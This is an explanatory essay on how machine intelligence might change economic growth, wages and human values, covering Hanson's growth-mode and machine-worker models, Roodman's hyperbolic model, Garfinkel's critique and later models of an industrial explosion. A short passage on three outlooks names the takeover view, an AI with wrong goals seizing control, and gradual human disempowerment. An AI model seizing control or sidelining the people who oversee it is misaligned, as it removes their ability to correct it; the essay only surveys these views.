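# What machine intelligence would do to economic growth, society and human values in the long run

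## The questions, and the ideas needed to follow them

Machine intelligence means machines that can do essentially every task a human worker can, at a similar or lower cost. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked how fast and how deeply it would change the economy and society, and whether human values would survive the change. Economists have mostly studied the first question and philosophers the second, but the answers depend on each other. An economy that doubled every eighteen months would double as many times in ten years as today's economy does in about a century and a half, and machines that did all the work would probably also make many of the decisions.

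### Machine intelligence

The definition of machine intelligence has to include cost, because a robot that nursed patients as well as a nurse does, but at fifty times the wage, would not replace nurses. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the more common name, artificial general intelligence or AGI, for nearly the same thing: AI that can perform almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than people could. Machine intelligence in this sense need not be invented on a particular day. It can arrive gradually, as computers get cheaper and better and firms give them one job after another. The economist Robin Hanson sets up the problem this way in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

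Engineers might build machine intelligence by writing or training software, which is AI in the usual sense, or by copying a human brain. A brain emulation, or em, is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but Hanson reasons that a simulation accurate enough in its neuronal connections could do any mental task the original brain could. The route matters for values as well as for economics, because an em would start with a real person's memories and loyalties rather than with whatever training produces in an AI.

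In December 2026 no machine meets the definition, though the gap has narrowed quickly in work done at a computer. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Part of the recent gain comes from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Tillman (2026), in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, thinks this approach has probably sped up AI progress in general. People still do most paid work, especially physical work, and developers' methods for controlling their systems are still imperfect.

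### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate lead to very large differences in output over time. An economy's doubling time is the number of years it needs to double its output, roughly 70 divided by the yearly growth rate in percent. At 3% a year, close to the recent world rate, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years. (The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a fraction; the approximation is slightly low when growth is fast.) Over 25 years, the 3% economy grows to about twice its size and the 30% economy to about 700 times its size.

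John Maynard Keynes (1930) calculated in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that every £1 of treasure Francis Drake brought home to England in 1580, growing at 3¼% a year, had become £100,000 by 1930. That took three and a half centuries. At 30% a year it would take 44 years, less than a working life.

Explosive growth here means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. A growth mode is a long period, such as farming or industry, in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate. The main economic dispute is whether machine intelligence would start a new, much faster mode. Much of it depends on weak links, which are tasks that machines have not yet taken over and that limit total output, however cheap the other tasks become. For example, if software could design a new drug in an afternoon but the trials still took six years,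 patients would still have to wait six years for the drug.

### Complements, substitutes and the labour share

A machine complements workers when it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does the work instead. The standard example is the horse. A carriage is useless without something to pull it, so better carriages made horses worth more. Cars then did the horses' work, and demand for horses collapsed even though it had been rising for decades.

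The same machine can substitute for some workers and complement others. Hanson pictures the economy as a long row of jobs, each worth more when the others are done well. A computer that takes over the bookkeeping substitutes for the bookkeeper and complements everybody else in the firm. Wages tend to rise while computers do only a few jobs, because they complement nearly all workers, but hardly any workers still benefit in this way once computers do most jobs. Automation can therefore raise wages for a long time and then lower them, and we can't tell from the rise when the fall will begin.

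Official statistics can also hide the turn. Wassily Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, applied the usual measure of productivity, output divided by the number of workers, to horses in the years when American farmers were replacing them with tractors. Harvests held steady while the number of horses fell, so the "productivity" of each remaining horse kept rising, even though horses were becoming a worse bargain every year. Rising output per worker likewise benefits workers only if employers still want them.

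The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work. It can fall while pay rises. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60, a labour share of 60%. If output doubles to 200 and the share drops to 40%, workers receive 80, a third more than before. If output instead grows fivefold to 500 and the share drops to 5%, they receive 25. People also get income from what they own. Hanson notes that human incomes could rise quickly even as wages fell, provided that humans kept a constant fraction of the capital.

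### What it would mean for values to survive

"Human values survive" can mean at least three things. It can mean that living people keep their influence over what happens. It can mean that later decision-makers, human or machine, care about similar things. Or it can mean that the future contains what we think is good, regardless of who runs it or what they care about.

These do not always go together, as a case described by the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1970 shows. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reproduces it in a timeline of early ideas. Machines take over, people become redundant and finally extinct, and the machines' society continues "in a complex and interesting manner". If we add to Good's story that the machines go on pursuing science, trade and exploration much as people did, then human influence has gone, but the ends that steer the world are still recognisably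 ours. Whether the result contains anything good is a separate question, which depends on whether the machines are conscious. If they are not, Good thought, it would all be pointless, because there would be "no one there to be interested". He gave that empty world a value of zero, and put human societies in which a few lived in luxury and most in misery below zero. Even someone who rejects this ranking can accept that people can keep control of the world and still make it a bad one.

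Writers on AI often combine all this into a single worry about humanity "losing control of its future". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that there is a fairly strong sense in which humanity never had control. Nobody decided that farming should displace hunting and gathering, or that slavery should become common. He proposed three narrower worries: that even the most powerful people will have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings, that future people will be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or that humanity will miss a rare chance to coordinate and take charge. He noted that any of these could happen even if AI systems behave roughly as their users intend. A reader replied that one can lose the potential for control without ever having exercised it, which seems right but is compatible with most of Garfinkel's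 point. His test of satisfaction needs some care, though, because people or machines shaped by competition to love their work might be very satisfied with lives that we would find appalling.

Value drift is change over time, that nobody chose, in what the dominant people or machines care about. Its opposite is value lock-in, where one set of values stays fixed for a very long time. Machine intelligence might bring either. Assadi points out that digital minds which people can copy and modify could evolve quickly under competition, and so could their goals. But he also observes that human societies' values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AGI systems need not die. They could store a detailed record of somebody's values without error, and if their goals drifted, someone could reset them to an earlier copy.

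### Earlier arguments

These questions are older than computers. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his main work, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had believed that labour-saving machines were good for every class, because the capital that had employed the displaced workers would employ them elsewhere. In the new chapter he said this was a mistake and gave a worked example.

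Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes each year to support workers. He makes a 10% profit, or £2,000. One year he has half his men build a machine while the other half produce food and necessaries as usual. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes out his £2,000 to live on, which leaves £5,500 to employ workers the next year, down from £13,000. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit still £2,000, so he has no reason to regret the machine, but more than half of the work has gone. Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

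He qualified this more than people who cite him tend to recall. He wrote that inventions come gradually and mostly affect where new savings are invested, rather than drawing capital out of existing jobs. He also argued that cheaper goods let capitalists save more, that those savings eventually employ people again, and that a country that discouraged machinery would only drive its capital abroad. For most of the two centuries since, events have fit these qualifications better than his example, because machines have on the whole raised the demand for labour. According to Hanson, the standard view among economists is that they will continue to do so.

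Keynes was hopeful in 1930. He used the term "technological unemployment" for the unemployment that results when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it, and called it a "temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected living standards in progressive countries to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, with perhaps a fifteen-hour working week. That requires growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year, so his forecast did not depend on explosive growth. He also expected the moral code to change once accumulating wealth no longer mattered much to society, and people to come to see the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity". He welcomed this change but dreaded what idleness would do to people bred to strive.

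Leontief was less sure that the phase would pass. The American manufacturing week had shrunk from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which spread the work among more people, but then it stopped shrinking. By 1982 he saw reasons to believe that human labour would not remain the "principal factor of production", now that machines were taking over the functions of the nervous system as well as those of muscle (quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2016). Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, compared the coming decline in the role of human workers to that of farm horses after the tractor. But he had also written in 1979 that people "are not horses", because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted them to vote for shorter hours and for policies that would maintain family incomes.

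The economists had left out machines that improve machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then of a baby Newton, and then teaching that machine how it was made and asking it to design a better one. Science would then develop explosively, and "human scientists might have to take a back seat". He expected mass unemployment as a side effect and guessed the date would be 1978. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition Gizmodo repeats in its account of him.

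Successionism is the position that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to replace humans as the main inhabitants of the future. The roboticist Hans Moravec was one of its forerunners. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw human culture passing from one generation of intelligent machines to the next without any need of human bodies, and humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not much mind this prospect, and he thought there was little choice, because sooner or later a virus or an asteroid would come along that only a larger and more capable civilisation could survive. His influence lasts. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host marvelled to a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

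### Three outlooks

Present-day opinion on the two questions falls largely into three camps, and some people have a foot in more than one.

Hanson expects fast competitive change, with competition rather than anyone's plan shaping what the economy's inhabitants are like. In his early model, the economy doubles every eighteen months. He sees no reason to single out AI, since human culture is already flexible enough to express a very wide range of values. Garfinkel quotes Hanson on this point but disagrees, arguing that human biology at least biases people strongly toward certain values and that AI systems need not share those biases.

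Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace people in them. Jan Kulveit and co-authors describe it in a 2025 paper. It does not require any AI to revolt. Leontief's voters might keep their votes, but firms and governments that no longer needed their work or taxes might still listen to them less and less.

The takeover view is that the main danger is an AI with the wrong goals seizing control, probably suddenly. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The view comes from Good's idea of self-improving machines that quickly become far more intelligent than humans. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from this idea and ask how to prevent such machines from causing a catastrophe.

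## What the long record of economic growth suggests

Hanson's expectation of very fast growth comes partly from economic theory and partly from history. Growth has sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings may have taken millennia. The ordinary forecast for this century, a sensible extrapolation from the last two centuries, is instead that growth will slow. Roodman (2020) summarises the reasoning in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Population growth is slowing and poorer countries will slow down as they catch up with richer ones, so world economic growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less.

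Among people who take the longer record seriously, Hanson sees a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, while others see one continuous acceleration. On either reading, growth could well speed up again, but both readings depend on estimates of ancient output that are often little better than guesses.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) starts from a series of world output compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody measured output in ancient times, so De Long inferred it from population estimates. Hanson kept De Long's figures back to 10,000 BC. For earlier dates he used two newer population estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

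He first fitted a simple sum of exponentials, in which each term is a growth mode with its own constant rate. A fast-growing term can start so small that it makes no visible difference for a long time, then overtake the others. Four terms fitted the series with an average error of 1.8%. One term was hard to interpret and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

Hanson therefore tried a second version with three terms, in which neighbouring modes can mix. If x is the old mode's output and y is the new mode's, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, total output is simply x + y. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farming substituting for hunting, because the two competed for land and labour,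 while industry complemented farming. The average error was 1.7%, with the same number of adjustable parameters as before.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, mixed version | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
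| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson also fitted a continuously accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the growth modes, because four exponentials have eight adjustable parameters, while a simple accelerating curve has two or three.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that future jumps will resemble past ones. In the mixed version, output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and it doubles about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. He added a third ratio, of about 150, by treating the growth of animal brains before humans (doubling every 34 million years) as an earlier mode. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

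An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow several million-fold in a year. Hanson admitted that it was hard to see how this could happen, but noted that forecasts of the earlier jumps would have seemed just as fantastic. I think a bigger problem is that the same exercise on the simple sum, which he also reports, gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The two-week figure therefore depends on preferring one of two models that fit the past almost equally well.

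### Continuous acceleration

The rival reading explains growth through ideas. A larger population finds more ideas, and each idea helps more people because one farmer can copy another's method of ploughing without the first farmer losing it. Through most of history, better technology mainly fed more people rather than making them richer, and the extra people then had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993 and fitted the model to a million years of population estimates. He also compared geographically isolated societies and found that those with more people at the start had developed technology faster. A critic in a 2022 LessWrong discussion, *Phase transitions and AGI*, objected that population explains only a small part of the differences between societies, since industry took off in Britain and the Netherlands rather than in China or India.

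Let the growth rate of output Y be s × Y^B. If B is 0, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, which is roughly the pattern that AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds in De Long's data. For any B above 0, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the last one took, so output doubles infinitely many times in a finite period and reaches infinity on a particular date.

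*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a toy example to show how ordinary economics can produce accelerating growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can triple every input, which multiplies output by nine, to 36. Standard growth models rule out this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it.

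Roodman's main contribution was a statistical model in which random shocks arrive at every moment and have lasting effects, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole later path of output. The model borrows from the mathematics of share prices. Earlier authors had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data. Roodman fitted his model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories, and actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output became infinite in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years.

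He does not believe the model's infinite result, and takes it as a sign that something the model leaves out, such as natural resources or the time people need to adopt inventions, must eventually matter. When he added resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that AI is the most plausible route to another explosion, if one comes.

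The model also fits badly in two places. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700 to predict output in 1820, actual output was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and the next two data points were also surprisingly high. All the data points since 1990 have been surprisingly low. The nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, which fits Hanson's account, and recent growth has not accelerated as Roodman's model requires.

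### The dispute over the data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the datasets behind the hyperbolic curves and found very little in them that could support the curves. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best-grounded datasets were, if anything, weakly in tension with a hyperbolic trend. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend running back to the first farmers. When he fitted a curve to population before 1700, his range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth.

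Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, granted much of this in his reply to Garfinkel's post. He said that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 would remove the apparent speed-up between the ancient and medieval periods, and that the real error could easily be larger. But he thought that discarding those numbers mostly returns us to what we would have believed without them. He would then favor continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer parameters and because growth did accelerate after 1500, when the data get better. Garfinkel replied that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow by such different means that separate growth modes are not implausible, even before looking at the data.

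Roodman responded that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, whereas any B above 0 produces the explosion. He also argued that saying growth "tended" to rise with output is not yet a testable claim, because any curve fits any data if we put no conditions on the leftover errors. To test it, one has to state what the errors should look like, for instance that they are independent of each other, and then check. Kremer's paper and Roodman's do this, but most of the literature, including Hanson's paper, does not. Roodman's check showed that his own errors come in runs and that his model is therefore incomplete. He conceded that growth may well accelerate in episodes.

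Roodman seems right about method, but a well-specified error term can't correct figures that someone inferred from a theory of population. He tested for bias by shifting the ancient figures up or down, the oldest by a factor of almost three, and the explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This rules out trouble from a consistent over- or underestimate, but not from a series whose shape is partly invented. Roodman had to fill gaps in the income data by assuming that income rises with population, so average income in his series falls after the Black Death, when historians think European incomes rose.

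Hanson's oldest mode has the same weakness. Roodman noticed that the estimate of half a million people appears to contain an arithmetic error, since the area and density in its source multiply to 9.65 million. The figure for two million years ago comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of modern people, whose number need not match the number of people then alive. These problems have fairly little effect on the average growth rate of the hunting mode. An older guess of 125,000 people a million years ago would give a doubling time of about 200,000 years instead of 224,000. But there is almost no evidence that growth was *steady* for two million years.

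### How the forecasts have done

Some of these extrapolations named dates that have now arrived. The oldest is partly a joke. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and announced that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

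In Hanson's mixed version, the industrial mode, with a doubling time of 6.3 years, dominates from 2020. That doubling time means growth of about 12% a year, and a participant in the *Phase transitions and AGI* discussion counted the absence of this acceleration against the model. This is a little unfair, because by "dominate" Hanson meant only that the industrial term becomes larger than the farming term. In his formula the growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weights are equal at the crossover. Growth in 2020 should therefore have been about 5.7%, and it would take most of another two centuries to reach 10%. Actual growth is about 3%, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about two, rather than the factor of four implied by the 12% figure.

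Total growth since 2000, when Hanson's data end, is a cleaner test. Output doubled by 2019, while the simple sum implies growth by a factor of about 2.4 and the mixed version about 2.7. Hanson had also tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the simple sum and 22-fold from the mixed version. The mixed version, which Hanson preferred and which produces the two-week doubling time, was less accurate in both tests.

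Hanson cited predictions by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil that computers could substitute for most human labour around the mid-2020s, once a desktop computer matched the raw computing ability of a brain. He added that formal models, including his own model of machine intelligence, indicated that the economy's doubling time might then fall to "a year or so", or much less. Neither has happened, so the date was too early. Nobody can yet test whether machine labour on that scale would lead to such fast growth.

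Roodman's forecast still has decades to run, but growth is already falling behind it. On his best-fit line, output should by now be growing at about 9% a year, rising from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037. Roodman reports that the same model, fitted only to data through 2000, puts the median explosion in 2031. Adding the data through 2019 delays it by sixteen years, to 2047. If De Long's figures are used instead of Roodman's, the model fitted through 2000 gives 2022.

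Vaguer forecasts could still prove right. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message from June 1998, Hanson suggested a faster growth mode "within the next 50 years or so", with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano expects the economy to be doubling every few years within roughly 20 to 80 years.

### What a handful of transitions can support

Hanson's method treats each jump as a random draw from the same distribution. He has three draws, one of which is about animal brains. The timing is even less certain than the speed. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of world output as the hunting or farming mode did, the mixed version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper. Counting the doublings of each mode separately gives 2067 or 2075. The simple sum gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162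 if based on animal brains.

Hanson reached a different answer in the same year using another kind of extrapolation. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), he observed that the share of the world's capital devoted to making more capital had been rising steadily, and that if this continued, very fast growth might become possible around 2150. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that this trend rested on three data points, leaving aside a fourth that Hanson called very crude, and Hanson did not dispute this. He was also cautious about the growth modes, writing in the abstract of a later version of his paper on them that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

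The record does support a more modest conclusion. Growth has sped up by a very large factor at least once, and someone in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would have missed it. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern. But he argues that, on either reading of history, the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century doesn't need extraordinary evidence just because it would break a long run of constant growth. This seems right, since that run is short by historical standards. But two economic transitions are too few to show whether the next one is twenty years away or three hundred, or whether machines will cause it.

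The hyperbolic account of growth is more useful for the mechanism it proposes than for its forecasts. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas, which raised output further. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses this loop to explain both the ten thousand years of acceleration and the last 150 years, in which income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate. He saw no sign in 2021 that this growth was speeding up. He attributes the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition, when richer families began having fewer children and extra output no longer led to more people. Machine intelligence could restore the loop, because an economy that can build its workers and researchers can turn extra output into more of them, whatever happens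 to the birth rate.

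## Models in which machines can replace every worker

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson worked out what might happen in an economy that can build its own workers. He changed the standard textbook growth model as little as he could, so that nobody could attribute a dramatic result to an unusual model. His main change was to let firms buy workers the way they buy computers.

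### How the model works

Output (Y) depends on the general level of technology (A), labour (L), ordinary computers (M), and all other capital, such as buildings, vehicles and education (K):

Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^g

The exponents measure how much each input matters. If a is 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Each input also makes the others more valuable, so ordinary computers complement workers. Hanson chose exponents that add up to less than 1, so doubling the labour and all the capital less than doubles output.

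Next he sets L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can do whatever a person can. Human labour grows only as fast as the population. Machine labour costs the same as any other computing, which keeps getting cheaper, and firms can buy as much of it as they want.

At first investors build no machine workers, because each would cost more than its work is worth. People do all the work and earn a steady fraction of output, so wages rise in line with output per person. Meanwhile machines keep getting cheaper, until a machine worker costs no more than a human one. Investors then build machine workers until an hour's wage equals the cost of an hour of machine labour, and from then on the price of computers determines wages.

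Suppose that a machine worker costs $100,000, that its price halves every two years, and that investors demand a return of 50% a year, which would be high today but reasonable in an economy growing this fast. The owner must earn about $85,000 a year to cover the return and the machine's loss of value. A person can therefore charge about $85,000 a year for the same work. Two years later the machine costs $50,000 and the person can charge about $42,000. After ten years the wage is below $3,000.

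### The worked example

The growth rate follows from how fast each input can grow. If interest rates are steady, other capital grows as fast as output. The stock of computers grows faster than output, by the rate at which their price falls. Adding up the contributions and solving for the growth of output gives

growth = (technology growth + a × population growth + g × rate of price fall) / (1 − b − g)

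The division accounts for reinvestment, since extra output becomes extra capital, which produces more output. When machines replace workers, firms can also buy labour at the price of computers, so labour's exponent moves from a to g.

Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, that population grows by 1.5% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuously compounded fall of 34.7% a year. He set b at 0.5. The last column below covers an economy in which people still want some services from other people, perhaps because having a human servant confers status.

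| | Before replacement | Full replacement | Some human-only jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and g | 0.25 and 0.02 | 0 and 0.27 | 0.05 and 0.22 |
| From technology | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| From population | 0.4% | 0 | 0.1% |
| From cheaper computers | 0.7% | 9.4% | 7.6% |
| Divide the total by | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Growth | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |

Growth becomes about ten times faster because the numerator rises fivefold and the denominator roughly halves. The number of machine workers grows even faster than output, at about 80% a year, so output per worker (human or machine) falls. In the last column, human wages eventually rise with the economy because people keep a fixed 5% share of output that machines cannot compete for.

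Hanson called his numbers conservative, and his results are sensitive to them. When he raised all the exponents by a fifth, and slowed the growth of technology to keep economic growth before replacement the same, the doubling time after replacement dropped below six months.

The falling price of computers matters even more. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the formula would give growth of only 4.3% after full replacement, the same as in the first column. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, it would give about 25%. So in this model, explosive growth requires both machine intelligence and computer prices that keep falling quickly.

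The relevant price is that of a whole worker, and a machine that lays bricks needs a body as well as a computer. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, more slowly than AI software. If the price of machine workers fell at those rates, Hanson's formula would give doubling times for the economy between ten months and almost three years.

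### Machines that take one job after another

In the simple model, machines become able to do every job at once. To make the change gradual, Hanson ranked jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers do every job where that advantage is below a certain level, and people do the rest. The level rises as computers get cheaper.

This version makes the rise and later fall of wages easy to calculate. The average wage is output per person multiplied by labour's share, and that share is proportional to the fraction of jobs that people still do. Labour's share shrinks by about a twentieth when machines go from doing 5% of jobs to 10%, which modest growth soon makes up, but the share halves when machines go from 90% to 95%.

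The middle of the transition could be quick. In Hanson's example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way along the line as in the job a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. Output per person would more than double over those years, but wages would fall by about a quarter because workers' share of output would drop by two-thirds. Wages can keep rising, however, if people's advantage in the last few jobs is large enough and has no upper limit.

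Hanson also tried separating hardware from software, and education from other capital. The results were much the same.

### Technology that improves with use

In the models so far, technology improves at a fixed rate, however large the economy becomes. In another variation, Hanson made it depend on experience, so general technology improves as the world produces more, and computers get cheaper as the world makes more of them. He set the strength of both effects to reproduce today's 16-year doubling time.

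A tiny amount of automation then greatly speeds up growth. Lowering a from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, whereas in the fixed-rate version the same change cuts it only to 14 years. At 0.24, growth never settles at a steady rate and keeps accelerating.

This seems too fragile to use for forecasting, because it would mean that machines need to take over only 4% of labour's role before growth runs away. Hanson's settings also attribute the whole fall in computer prices to production experience and none of it to research. He was probably wise to rely on the fixed-rate version for his main results.

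Later models use related mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, production generates data that let machines take over more tasks. If firms also accumulate capital, output becomes infinite in finite time. This happens even though machines and workers can complement each other at any given moment, because the range of tasks that machines can do keeps widening.

### Which results hold in other models

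Economists have since written many models with the same premise, which *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares in a common framework. Much depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms switch from one to the other when their relative cost changes. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, just as extra laptops soon become useless without extra people to use them. If it is above 1, capital can keep output growing by itself. Most estimates for today's economy are at or below 1, and machine intelligence would raise the elasticity.

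The survey's results for an economy that automates production, but not research, look like this:

| How well machines replace people | Is land or another resource scarce? | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely but imperfectly | No | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise, ever faster |
| Perfectly | No | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Flat |
| Closely but imperfectly | Yes | Permanently faster | Falls to zero | Could rise or fall |
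| Perfectly | Yes | Permanently faster | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

Faster growth and a collapsing labour share appear in every row, but Hanson's falling wages appear only in some. In these models, wages generally fall only if workers compete with machines for something scarce, such as land. If nothing is scarce, robots are like immigrants with the same skills as the locals. Once investors have built enough equipment for everybody, the locals earn what they did before. Hanson's model has no explicit land, but his assumption that doubling every input less than doubles output has the same effect.

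In a longer version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020) add scarce land to Hanson's model. Wages then fall to zero if technological progress improves robots and other equipment at the same rate, but stagnate if it improves only the other equipment.

Accounting for land also partly addresses the worry about steady price falls. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If capital can do everything else, technology that improves 1% a year eventually supports growth of about 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital's share is a third, because nearly all of the economy can then reproduce itself. Hanson's exponents leave 23% of income to inputs that can't be reproduced, so his model needs rapidly falling prices to produce explosive growth, while theirs does not. If nothing could substitute for the scarce resource, its owners would eventually receive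 nearly all income and growth would stop.

Growth does not speed up in every model. In one that the survey covers, young people save out of their wages and old people spend everything they have. Better robots lower wages, so the young save less and output ends up lower than before. But this assumption about saving conflicts with the evidence, which shows that people who live off capital tend to save more than people who live off wages.

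In another model, growth depends on whether robots can build robots. If they can do every job except that one, a shortage of human robot-builders eventually stops growth, though at a higher level of output. Growth continues only if robot labour used to make robots produces more robot labour than it uses up. Automating robot-building therefore matters most for growth, and an economy that managed it could grow very fast while still employing human nannies and priests.

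Trammell and Korinek also argue that machines could replace every worker without sudden technical progress. If machines that can do all work are possible, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. This argument depends on wages continuing to rise, and it doesn't show when they will be high enough.

### How fast machines could build more machines

Hanson assumed that firms can produce capital instantly and that it never wears out. Both assumptions are false, and both make growth look faster.

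*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) tests them with input-output tables, a method that Leontief invented in the 1930s. The tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He replaced the workers with robots and chips and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. He found that output would double in about a year with no new technology.

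Robots are a small part of the cost. His longer technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. A robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in a little over two years. The slow step is producing the steel, machine tools and power stations.

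Construction delays slow growth less than their length suggests, because builders commit materials gradually. A factory that takes six months to finish ties up the average piece of material for only three. With realistic delays, Binder still gets a doubling time well under two years. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it all, the economy would double every 20 months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which lets firms adapt their production methods to robots, the range of doubling times falls to between four and eight months.

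Binder's estimate and Hanson's 18 months rest on different assumptions, so one does not confirm the other. Hanson's estimate depends on computers continuing to get cheaper, whereas Binder assumes that machines never improve. Binder's economy still grows fast because doubling the number of mines, factories and robots doubles output. In Hanson's model, the same doubling raises output by only about 70%. If that figure is right and there is no technical progress, as Binder assumes, growth would not be explosive.

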